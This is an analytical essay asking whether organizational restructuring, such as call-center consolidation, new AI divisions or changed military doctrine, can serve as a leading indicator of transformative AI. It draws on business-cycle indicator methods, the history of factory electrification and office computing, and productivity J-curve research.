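# Organizational Restructuring as a Leading Indicator of Transformative AI Adoption

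## What is being forecast and what makes an indicator early

A leading indicator is a measure that tends to move before the outcome a forecaster wants to predict. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) mostly watch how much computing power goes into AI systems and how well those systems score on standard tests called benchmarks. Organizational change could be another leading indicator. A company or ministry that comes to depend on a technology tends to reorganize around it by merging departments, hiring different people, moving money and changing who may approve what. Much of this happens in public, and some of it may happen well before economic statistics show any effect.

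When an insurer creates an AI division or a defense ministry creates a drone command, the organization may have changed how it works, or its leaders may only have wanted something to announce. To tell which, a forecaster needs to specify an outcome and count how often similar moves were followed by it and how often they were not. The hypothesis to test is that reorganization usually follows capability and precedes measurable economic or military effects, with exceptions in both directions.

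### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave two definitions of transformative AI. The short one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Because this left so much to judgment, he added a detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which would do:

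- AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver.

That is a very high bar. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it.

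People also call much smaller changes transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the uses of the word into three levels. At every level the change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. "Narrowly transformative" AI would cause such a change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war. "Transformative" AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did, and the paper names a pervasive rise in productivity as a key indicator of it. Only "radically transformative" AI would match the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's term belongs at that top level, and so does the outcome at issue here, which is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

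An outcome like that is hard to forecast because nobody can put a date on it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the industrial revolution in Britain between the middle of the eighteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, a range too wide to show whether a sign came two years early. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, used a threshold that is easier to check, AI replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, but acknowledged that the definition left substantial ambiguity. Forecasters therefore have to test signs against nearer outcomes, such as a redesigned department or a rise in an industry's output per hour, and then argue separately that those outcomes are steps toward transformation. Much of the uncertainty is in that second argument. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow that radical change could arrive without smaller changes to warn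 of it, in which case reorganizations would give little warning.

### Four stages in a claims department

AI moves from the laboratory to changing the economy in four stages: a capability exists, people use it, an organization redesigns its work around it, and output, or a state's power, changes. News reports often treat these stages as one. Travelers, a large American insurer, has supplied enough detail about its claims department to show how far apart they can be.

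An AI capability exists as soon as some model can do a task reliably in a trial, whether or not any company has bought it. For example, a driver may phone an insurer to report an accident, a step the industry calls first notice of loss. According to OpenAI (2026), whose models the insurer Travelers uses, an AI voice assistant can now handle that call from start to finish, answering questions about the policy, collecting the details and submitting the claim.

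Travelers put the assistant on its phone lines in January 2026, starting in eight states and expanding countrywide within two months, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also reports that 90 percent of customers complete their claims through the assistant, though this figure is probably flattering because it comes from a vendor's success story. Coverager's *Travelers leans into AI, reaffirms confidence in IAs* reports that more than 20,000 Travelers employees regularly use AI tools. All of this counts as adoption, meaning any use of AI by an organization, however slight. Travelers could have 20,000 regular users while every department works much as it did before.

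Redesign is a stronger condition than integration, which means that recurring work depends on AI, so that removing the AI would force the organization to redesign the work. Coverager's *Travelers reports fourth quarter and full year results* says that more than half of the company's claims are eligible for straight-through processing, in which software takes a claim from filing to payment without an adjuster. Two-thirds of eligible customers choose this route, so it handles roughly a third of all claims. The claim call centers have lost a third of their staff, and Travelers is merging four centers into two.

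Customers who reach Travelers' voice assistant can ask for a live specialist at any point in the call, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). If Travelers switched the assistant off while it still had enough specialists, callers would go to them and little else would change. Once two centers have closed and their staff have left, switching it off would mean rebuilding part of the department. The software could be identical in both cases, so the difference would appear in a list of open call centers but not in any benchmark.

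The same case shows how easily an indicator can be attributed to the wrong technology. Carrier Management (2026) reported the one-third cut in January, citing remarks by the chief executive, Alan Schnitzer. The voice assistant had been running for about a week by then, so it cannot have caused a reduction that had already happened. The report links the department's gains to investment in automation, straight-through processing and analytics.

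As for output, the savings appear in one company's loss adjustment expense, the cost of investigating and settling claims. A rise in productivity across the whole insurance industry would be a much bigger change, and transformation would be far bigger still.

Redesign doesn't always reduce the number of jobs, so a forecaster who tracks only headcount can miss it. The home insurer Hippo built a new AI claims workflow so that its current staff could handle 30 to 35 percent more claims, according to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026).

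### Leading, coincident and lagging

Economists have worked on a version of this problem for recessions and recoveries since the 1930s. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) examined 487 American data series at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) to find the ones that turned upward at a consistent time relative to business revivals. To measure leads and lags, they first had to date the revivals, which was hard because a revival is a cumulative process that may last a year or more. They dated each revival to the month around which the upturns in many kinds of activity clustered.

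In their account, an ideal indicator would always lead by the same interval, preferably six months. They found no such indicator, and kept 71 series, mostly by a two-thirds rule. A series qualified if it behaved the same way in at least two-thirds of the revivals it covered, whether by leading, lagging, or turning within three months of the revival. They declined to call the list a "forecasting" machine and thought it unsafe to judge by any one series.

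The classification that grew out of this work is still in use. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, published in 2001 by the business research group that maintains the main American indexes, divides series by timing:

- Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before the economy does.
- Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, turn with it and so define the cycle.
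- Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn afterwards.

Even the coincident series, which serve as the benchmark, can diverge. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) charts the series that the NBER's dating committee follows. Recent revisions lowered industrial production and raised gross domestic product, and labor market and output data still differ.

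Whether a series leads or lags depends on the outcome being forecast, and a series that lags one turn in the economy often helps to predict the next. The handbook's lagging indicators, for example, mostly track the costs of doing business, which climb late in an expansion and help to end it. The ratio of the coincident index to the lagging index therefore turned down eight to eleven months before the business cycle peaks of 1970 to 1990.

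Reorganization can also lag one change and lead another. A company closes a call center after AI becomes capable of answering the calls, around the time it integrates AI into its work, and maybe before the industry's productivity changes. If the models could do the job two years before the closure, the closure is a late indicator of capability but could still be an early indicator of productivity. Karnofsky's definitions also refer to different stages. The clause about most full-time jobs concerns what AI systems are *capable* of, and AI could satisfy it before any employer had changed anything. The short definition requires an actual transition. Reorganization could easily lag the capability and lead the transition.

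How good a candidate is it? The Conference Board applies six tests to a series:

- It must conform to the cycle.
- It must keep consistent timing.
- It must make economic sense.
- Its data must come from reliable collection.
- It must move smoothly from month to month.
- It must come out promptly.

Organizational signs make economic sense as indicators, since a firm plausibly has to rearrange its work before it gets the full benefit of a new tool. Many are also available promptly. Moore (1950) observed in *Criteria for Selecting Indicators* that a delay in publication is often reason enough to reject a series. Organizational signs do badly on smoothness, because a company may reorganize once in five years, and worse on data quality, because companies choose what to announce and how to word it. Surveys of AI use have a related problem. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026),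 which also separates AI use from AI integration, does not merge the main adoption surveys into one series because they cover different populations and use different definitions.

Conformity and timing are the main difficulty because transformative AI has not happened yet and earlier technologies offer only a few cases. Moore calculated how often a series would lead repeatedly by luck alone, assuming a 43 percent chance of leading at any given turn. It would lead at least four times in six turns 22 percent of the time, but at least fourteen times in twenty-one, the same two-thirds, only 2.5 percent of the time.

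### Hits, false alarms and lead time

Three quantities describe how well a sign performs. Lead time is the interval between the sign and the outcome it is meant to announce. The hit rate is the share of cases with the outcome in which the sign appeared beforehand. A false alarm is a sign that appears although the outcome does not follow within the stated period, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases *without* the outcome in which the sign appeared anyway. Here are invented counts for 100 insurers over two years:

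| | Claims work redesigned within two years | Not redesigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI division | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| No new AI division | 5 | 56 | 61 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The hit rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 24 out of 80, or 30 percent. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which means that insurers that go on to redesign their claims work are 2.5 times as likely to create a new division as those that don't. Yet 24 of the 39 new divisions, more than 60 percent, led to no redesign, because only 20 of the 100 insurers in the example redesigned their claims work. Hearing of a new division raises the chance of redesign from 20 percent to 38 percent, which is useful to know but still leaves redesign less likely than not.

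By an old rule of thumb, three straight monthly falls in the Conference Board's leading index mean a recession is coming. The handbook's text reports twelve such warnings from 1959 to 1999, but its table lists thirteen, four of them false. One of the four began in November 1978, fourteen months before a business cycle peak, and counts as false only because the window for a correct warning was twelve months. Someone who chooses the window after seeing the results can therefore reclassify some false warnings as correct.

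The handbook measures lead time from the first month of decline, but nobody can see a three-month decline until three months have passed, and before 2001 the figures typically arrived about five weeks after the month ended. With those delays subtracted, the rule gave a usable warning within the twelve-month window before only three of the six recessions. Lead time for an organizational sign should likewise be measured from when outsiders can see the change.

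Combining measures helps, up to a point. A stricter rule in the handbook required a steep six-month fall in the index along with declines in more than half of its components. It picked up all six recessions with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones, though its lead ranged from twelve months to none. *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) gave the Conference Board's projection of a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early in 2023. The Conference Board (2023) still read the index as pointing to a recession within twelve months. No recession came, and by February 2024 the Conference Board (2024) had withdrawn the signal. Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023) cites studies in which nearly half of the downturns that such indexes predicted were false signals, and explains that indicators which work in one cycle may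 fail in the next. The Conference Board's index had decades of data and a well-defined outcome behind it. Organizational signs of AI start with far less data, so a forecaster should expect them to do worse.

### What each measure tracks

Computing power is an input. The amount used to train a system is evidence about the capability stage, and the amount used to run systems for customers is evidence about use. Benchmark scores measure capability directly, under test conditions. Investment is a vaguer indicator. Gondauri and Batiashvili treat total AI investment as a broad signal of where capital is going and warn against reading it as a direct measure of new productive capital. None of these indicators shows whether organizations have reached the stage of redesigning their work. Organizational signs might, but they may not add anything to a forecast that already uses compute and benchmarks.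 They can also appear before that stage, since a company can set up an AI division before it has any AI worth using.

An organizational sign is an observable change in one of five areas. *Structure* covers which units exist and who reports to whom, as when four call centers become two. *Hiring* covers whom an organization recruits, retrains and lets go. *Budget* covers how money is allocated, and in particular whether AI spending has moved from a pilot fund into a department's ordinary costs. *Decision rights* determine who or what may approve an action, and they change when software starts paying claims without an adjuster's approval. *Doctrine* is an armed force's official account of how it will fight, which shapes its training, units and purchases. Companies have no close equivalent, though an operating manual serves some of the same purposes.

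Some of these signs cost an organization much more than others. Creating a new division requires an announcement and a few salaries. An insurer that lets software pay claims risks its own money every day, which few managers would do for show.

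## When factories and offices reorganized around electricity and computers

American factories began running machinery on electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. American companies bought computers in large numbers in the 1980s, and national productivity growth picked up only in the second half of the 1990s. Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they have uses across the economy and keep improving. A common explanation for both delays is that such technologies need complementary investment in training, redesigned work, data and organizational structure before they raise productivity.

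If that is right, someone who watched organizations change should have been able to predict the gains. For electricity, this would have worked only in part. The first factories designed around electric motors opened more than twenty years before the surge, too early to be much use in predicting it. Factories with a motor on every machine became common at about the same time as the surge, so they would have given little advance warning.

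### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used contemporary engineers' accounts to reconstruct how American factories changed their source of power between 1880 and 1930. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried power from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When the engine or a line shaft broke, production stopped in a whole room or even the whole factory.

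Factories first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill got cheap power by wire from a dam upriver, but its working floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories went further and adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, which was probably the first large example, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. One shop could work overtime without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. The short shafts could also point in almost any direction, which gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown,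 Connecticut, with six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving the shafts in those wings by belt from a central shaft would have been very awkward.

The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no line shafts. Only unit drive freed the layout of the factory floor, because even a short shaft forces the machines it drives to line up along it. Managers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, move one machine without stopping the others, and run overhead cranes through the space that belts had filled. The US Government Printing Office made room for forty more presses without adding floor area. Buildings could also be lighter, since their roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that owners had to change how they recruited, trained and paid workers, who now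 had more autonomy.

Layout mattered much more than savings in power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901, found that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers with good results were probably the most likely to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but even a much smaller gain would have exceeded the coal savings. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

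A few manufacturers had unit drive before 1900, but it did not become common until the 1920s, partly because of the cost of motors. A motor that drove a group of machines could be sized for their average load, but a motor that drove one machine had to handle that machine's maximum load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Another reason was that toolmakers still built machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their product line for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

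Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, write that electrification gained real momentum after 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially. In their account, however, the existing factories mattered more, because an owner would lose money by scrapping a serviceable plant full of shafts. The favorable investment climate of the 1920s gave firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start.

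### What an observer could have seen in 1900, 1910 and 1920

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made this delay well known among economists with a 1990 paper called *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long it lasted:

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
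|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 14 percent in the first of these decades, 12 percent in the second and 72 percent in the third. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose by half.

In 1900 an observer would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Most factories still ran on steam and shafts. But someone who read the engineering journals could have found descriptions of the Keating factory, the shops at Schenectady and a nut and bolt works near Niagara Falls with specialized, separately powered departments. These plants had reorganized and depended on electricity, but they were rare, and the surge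 in productivity was still two decades away.

By 1910 the signs of reorganization were much more visible. A quarter of driving capacity was electric, though group drive was still the main form and factories generated most of the electricity themselves. Most engineers had accepted by 1904 that nearly all large tools would eventually have their own motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation work for free, partly because the productivity gains did not come automatically. Factories were installing cranes in space that belts had once blocked. But hiring had hardly changed. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, and employers did not yet have much reason to be selective. A forecaster who took the new buildings and machines as a sign of a productivity surge within five years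 would have been wrong.

1920 would have been a much better time to make the same forecast. More than half of driving capacity was now electric, and most of the electricity came from utilities. Ford's moving assembly line had matured at Highland Park just before the war, and the company was openly explaining the method to other manufacturers. New plants were increasingly single-story buildings with machines laid out in sequence. Employers were also raising their hiring standards and keeping workers longer. Yet the latest figures put output per hour only 12 percent higher than ten years before, so anyone relying on productivity alone would have missed what was about to happen.

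A forecaster would have needed to know how common the new factories were, but Devine found that no one had ever collected comprehensive data on which drive systems factories used. He had to infer the spread of unit drive from debates at engineering meetings, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities. One official statistic, power capacity per unit of capital, happened to reflect the change. It had barely moved for thirty years, but between 1919 and 1929 it rose by more than a third, largely because unit drive needs so much motor capacity. The ratio would have been a good sign of reorganization, but the figures come only once a decade, so it is impossible to say whether it rose before productivity or along with it.

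Hiring is also hard to interpret. After war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, the real hourly wage of industrial labor was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Expensive labor gives employers a reason to choose workers carefully, whatever powers the machines. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to both electrification and the change in the labor market. They think the two reinforced each other, because an electrified plant was vulnerable to disruption and needed reliable, experienced people. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected all of manufacturing, but electrification and the labor market both did.

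### Shorter delays in Britain and Japan

Other countries offer a partial check on the American sequence. David and Wright compare growth in total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined). In American manufacturing, productivity by this measure grew 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, 5.3 percent a year over the next decade, and slightly under 2 percent a year from 1929 to 1937.

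Britain built its electricity supply later. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster in the eight years after 1929 than in the five years before, as one would expect if a lack of cheap power had been holding it back. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but the gains were much smaller. Productivity growth in British manufacturing averaged 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War. David and Wright suggest that American high schools were producing people who could learn a succession of new routines, while in Britain apprenticeship was declining and nothing had replaced it.

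In Japan the change went faster and, by 1930, further than in the United States. Cotton spinners moved from group drive to unit drive over roughly the same years as American factories. But many small weaving and match-making workshops had never used steam. They first mechanized with small electric motors, so they had no old layout to replace. Japanese manufacturing productivity grew by 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s, about twice the rate of the decades before and after, according to the estimates David and Wright prefer. Older estimates show growth slowing in the 1920s, so the timing is less certain than in the American case.

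Both countries copied methods that Americans had spent decades working out, and caught up quickly. This is a reason not to assume that AI will repeat the American delay of thirty or forty years. Once some firms have found an arrangement that works, others may need only a few years to copy it. David and Wright also suspect that the First World War held up the redesign of American factories and left a backlog for the 1920s, so part of the delay may have been bad luck.

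Some economic historians doubt that the general-purpose technology framework is useful. Ristuccia and Solomou, of the University of Cambridge, use the spread of electricity to challenge its claim that such a technology must bring a lasting rise in productivity growth. If they are right, a forecaster who correctly spots a reorganization still can't assume that a surge in productivity growth will follow.

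### Computers and the way offices worked

Many offices treated the personal computer much as the Ponemah mill treated the electric motor. In the 1980s, as David and Wright describe, general-purpose personal computers replaced machines built for one task, such as dedicated word processors. The new machines were more flexible and produced better-looking documents, but the structure of work changed very little. Some companies used them mainly as terminals for their existing mainframes. Adoption was still rapid, with computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment rising from under 2 percent in 1979 to 13.8 percent in 1990.

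Some firms did reorganize, and economists could compare them with firms that had not. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (1999), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined data on the computers that large American companies owned with a survey of how those companies organized work. The final version, from 2002, based its main estimates on about 250 firms. The economists tested whether computers, decentralized work and skilled employees were complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the others. They checked whether firms with more of one also had more of the others, and whether firms that combined them produced more from the same inputs.

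Both tests supported the idea. Firms that used information technology heavily tended to give front-line workers broader jobs, move decisions further down the hierarchy and rely more on self-managing teams. Both computer use and this style of organization were associated with more skilled workers. So a forecaster in the 1990s could have learned something about a firm's use of computers from which decisions its workers were allowed to make. But the survey recorded each firm's organization only once, in the mid-1990s, so it cannot show whether the teams or the computers came first. It's also possible that good managers simply adopted both.

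A companion study, *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), examined timing by following 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. It compared the growth of each firm's computer stock with the growth of its productivity, both year to year and over longer periods. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as an ordinary investment would. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that firms slowly reorganized to suit the computers, and that the long-run figure includes the return on those changes. Errors in measuring computer stocks could account for some of the difference, because they distort short-run comparisons more than long-run ones.

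Five to seven years is a useful lead time for a forecaster, and national statistics lagged even further. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the link between computers and productivity had appeared well before the surge in the national figures. The rough order was therefore that firms bought computers, reorganized and got better results, and then national productivity rose, though these stages overlapped a good deal.

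During the same years many companies set out deliberately to reorganize around computers, an effort known as business process reengineering. Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched the idea in 1990 with an article that told managers to abolish old procedures instead of automating them. His best-known case was Ford's accounts payable department in North America, where more than 500 people spent much of their time matching purchase orders, delivery records and invoices. Ford had hoped to cut the staff by about 20 percent with new computer systems. Then its managers learned that Mazda did this work with five people, a difference too large to be explained by Mazda's smaller size. Ford got rid of invoices. A clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against a shared database, and the computer issued the payment. Hammer reported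 that the staff fell by 75 percent.

Few companies did as well. In their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and James Champy estimated that 50 to 70 percent of the organizations that tried reengineering did not get the dramatic results they wanted. They called the estimate unscientific, but as promoters of the method they had no reason to exaggerate its failures. A forecaster who expected a breakthrough at every company that announced reengineering would have been wrong at least half the time. National productivity growth did rise a few years later, so the announcements may have been a better indicator for the economy than for any one company. The rise doesn't show that reengineering was the cause.

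### The productivity J-curve

A company in the middle of reorganizing can look less productive than one that has changed nothing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled this effect in a 2021 paper and called it the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

The model starts from growth accounting, which finds productivity growth by subtraction:

measured productivity growth = growth of output − (labor's share of costs × growth of labor) − (capital's share of costs × growth of capital)

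The result depends on what statisticians count as output and as capital. A company's accounts record the purchase of a machine as an investment, but they usually record spending on developing a new procedure and teaching it to staff only as a cost, even though the procedure will also be useful for years. While employees are building this asset, measured output is too low because it leaves the asset out. Later, the asset helps produce ordinary output, but because it is missing from the capital figures, the formula subtracts too little and measured productivity growth is too high.

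Suppose each of a firm's 100 employees produces $100,000 worth of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and rebuild the firm's procedures around AI. In the third year, they go back to serving customers and everyone uses the new procedures.

| | Counted output | Counted output per employee | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
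| Year 1 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| Year 2 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| Year 3 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

The measured changes in productivity, a fall of 10 percent and then a jump of 28 percent, are both wrong. The firm lost no productivity in the first two years, because it was also building an asset worth $2 million at cost. If such an asset normally earns 15 percent a year, $300,000 of the output in year 3 is the return on it, and the true gain in productivity is about 12 percent.

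These effects can be large for a whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure by the end of 2017, after adjusting for the unmeasured investments that went with computer hardware and software.

Because of the J-curve, a fall in productivity after a reorganization is not a reason to stop treating reorganization as a leading indicator. But a firm that wastes two years on a useless redesign will have the same accounts for those years as the firm in the example. An enthusiast can therefore explain away any disappointing figure by saying that the firm is still at the bottom of the J. Forecasters can guard against this only by saying in advance how long the dip may last. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results for computers suggest that five to seven years would be reasonable, although AI may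 be faster.

Some evidence suggests that the same thing happens with AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers with Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Plants that took up AI for industrial uses became less productive and less profitable at first, and the losses were concentrated among older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production, such as monitoring targets. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but that comparison includes only plants that survived, so it probably overstates the later gains. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, cite these results as confirmation that AI, like earlier technologies, raises productivity only when firms also invest in management, skills and redesigned processes.

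### Does AI need reorganization at all?

AI may be able to reorganize the workplace that adopts it, unlike electric motors and the computers of the 1980s. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that companies would soon be able to hire what he called a drop-in remote worker, an AI agent that joins a company much as a new employee does. It would use the same software, messages and documents as its human colleagues. He expected it to need very little of the extensive, tedious integration work that weaker systems would require.

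The costs of electrification help explain why this could be right. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved so little that factory owners had to change the layout to gain much. Wages are a far bigger cost than fuel ever was. If a company spends 40 percent of its budget on remote work and AI can do that work for a quarter of the price, the company would save 30 percent of its total costs without changing its procedures. AI could also do some of the reorganizing, since much of it is writing software, documenting procedures and training people. This would make complementary investment cheaper and quicker.

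Some kinds of AI seem easier to adopt than others. Pulito and colleagues point out that generative AI is often available through cheap public tools and needs little infrastructure. Machine learning and computer vision usually require investment in data systems, expertise and organizational redesign. But a technology that is easy to install, as the motor at Ponemah was, isn't necessarily valuable.

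New firms may instead bypass the old ones. Devine found that utilities had trouble selling electricity to manufacturers with their own generators, because few were willing to write off working equipment. Companies building new plants were much better customers. A firm that starts today can design its work around AI from the beginning, so it will never have to reorganize. If most of the gains come this way, the org charts of established companies won't change until they start losing business. In that case, a forecaster would do better to look for young firms with very high revenue per employee. But even new factories had to wait for cheap power and for machines built to take motors. Similarly, a new insurer or hospital needs a license, capital and people who trust it, which AI does not supply.

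Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the opposite view from Aschenbrenner about what sets the pace. They consider AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery takes three years and testing takes seven, making discovery instantaneous would only reduce the total from ten years to seven. They want people to work on making trials faster, for example by testing more in computer simulations.

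Their strongest argument is that much of what slows a company down lies outside anyone's job, in approvals, liability, contracts and the habits of customers and regulators. An insurer that hired a thousand drop-in workers tomorrow would still have to decide which of them could pay a claim, up to what amount, and who would answer for mistakes. Changing these decision rights is reorganization even if every job title stays the same. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that it will spread slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too great for such comparisons.

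Each side is probably right about some kinds of work. A drop-in worker is easiest to imagine in jobs like writing software or preparing accounts, where someone can hand over the whole task and check the result. It is much harder to imagine where the work depends on physical equipment or someone else's permission. Since most large organizations contain both kinds of work, reorganization may be a better leading indicator in some departments than in others.

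Comparing companies could settle more of this than further argument about electricity. If companies that use AI heavily but have not reorganized gain as much as those that have, then Aschenbrenner is right, and organizational changes such as smaller departments will mostly follow the gains. If the companies that have not reorganized gain little until they redesign their work, reorganization will come first, as it seems to have done with computers. McElheran's results favor the second outcome, but they concern industrial AI up to 2021, which was far less capable than a drop-in remote worker.

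## When armed forces reorganized around new weapons

A company that redesigns its work usually learns within a few years whether the change succeeded, but an army may have to wait twenty years for a war to test its changes. Until then, it writes doctrine, forms units, buys equipment and promotes officers based on a guess about how the next war will go, and it does most of this in public. Historians can often date both the reorganization and the war that tested it, which is much harder to do for electrified factories. Drone and AI commands are the latest example, but older reorganizations are more useful here because their results are known.

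*Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999), a study for DARPA, lists the steps by which a new weapon changes how armed forces fight: a technology, a device, a complete system, a concept for using it in battle, and finally a doctrine and units built around it. Outsiders can easily miss the first steps, but in the last ones officers have to win arguments, run experiments and ask for money, which leaves traces in professional journals and the trade press. Hundley knew of only two twentieth-century military revolutions that gave no such signals beforehand, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. The atomic bomb mattered more than anything else on his list, so secrecy can hide even the largest changes.

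### Andrew Marshall and the search for early signs

Andrew Marshall spent much of his career looking for such signals. From 1973 to 2015 he directed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compares the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals. In his foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), he recalls that in the mid to late 1970s his staff noticed Soviet officers writing about a coming period of major change in warfare. The Soviets were thinking more about where the new technology would lead, even though the Americans were the ones developing it.

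Around 1990 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, who had just joined the office, to work out whether the Soviets were right. Krepinevich's July 1992 assessment concluded that they were, and that a change on this scale would involve new organizations as well as new weapons. Marshall suggested looking for promising innovations through war games, field exercises and experimental units, and encouraging them by opening new career paths and protecting innovative officers. In a 1994 memo included in *Marshall at the Revolution* (Marshall, 2011), he argued that the countries that did well in the first years of the Second World War had already changed their organizations and training.

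In *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), Krepinevich counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. Each combined new technology, systems that used it, new ways of operating and changed organizations. The major armed forces usually all got the technology fairly quickly, and those that fell behind had mostly failed to develop new concepts and units.

Krepinevich therefore rejected the popular claim that the effectiveness of American guided weapons in the 1991 Gulf War showed the revolution had already happened. He pointed out that US forces had fought without dramatic changes in doctrine or major new kinds of units, and that they had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as in the Linebacker air operations over Southeast Asia in 1972. He concluded that the revolution was still in its early stages. As his argument shows, checking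 whether organizations have restructured can keep people from mistaking an impressive capability for a completed change.

His own forecast was harder to check, because he thought the transition might take several decades or might arrive within ten or fifteen years, and almost any result would fit that range. The military historian Christopher Lawrence, who reposted an earlier Marshall memo in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (Lawrence, 2025), says he has always believed in an evolution in military affairs rather than a revolution. The two sides have no agreed test for when the revolution has arrived, so neither can show that the other was wrong.

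### What three theories tell an observer to watch

Political scientists disagree about who makes armed forces change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen used two theories to explain the doctrines of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Organization theory predicts that armed forces will resist change because it threatens their budgets, status and routines. Balance-of-power theory predicts that a growing foreign threat will push civilian leaders to overrule the military. British air defense in the late 1930s fits these predictions well, because ministers pressed the Royal Air Force to buy fighters although its leaders preferred bombers. If Posen is right, an observer should watch for rising threats, recent defeats and ministers who intervene.

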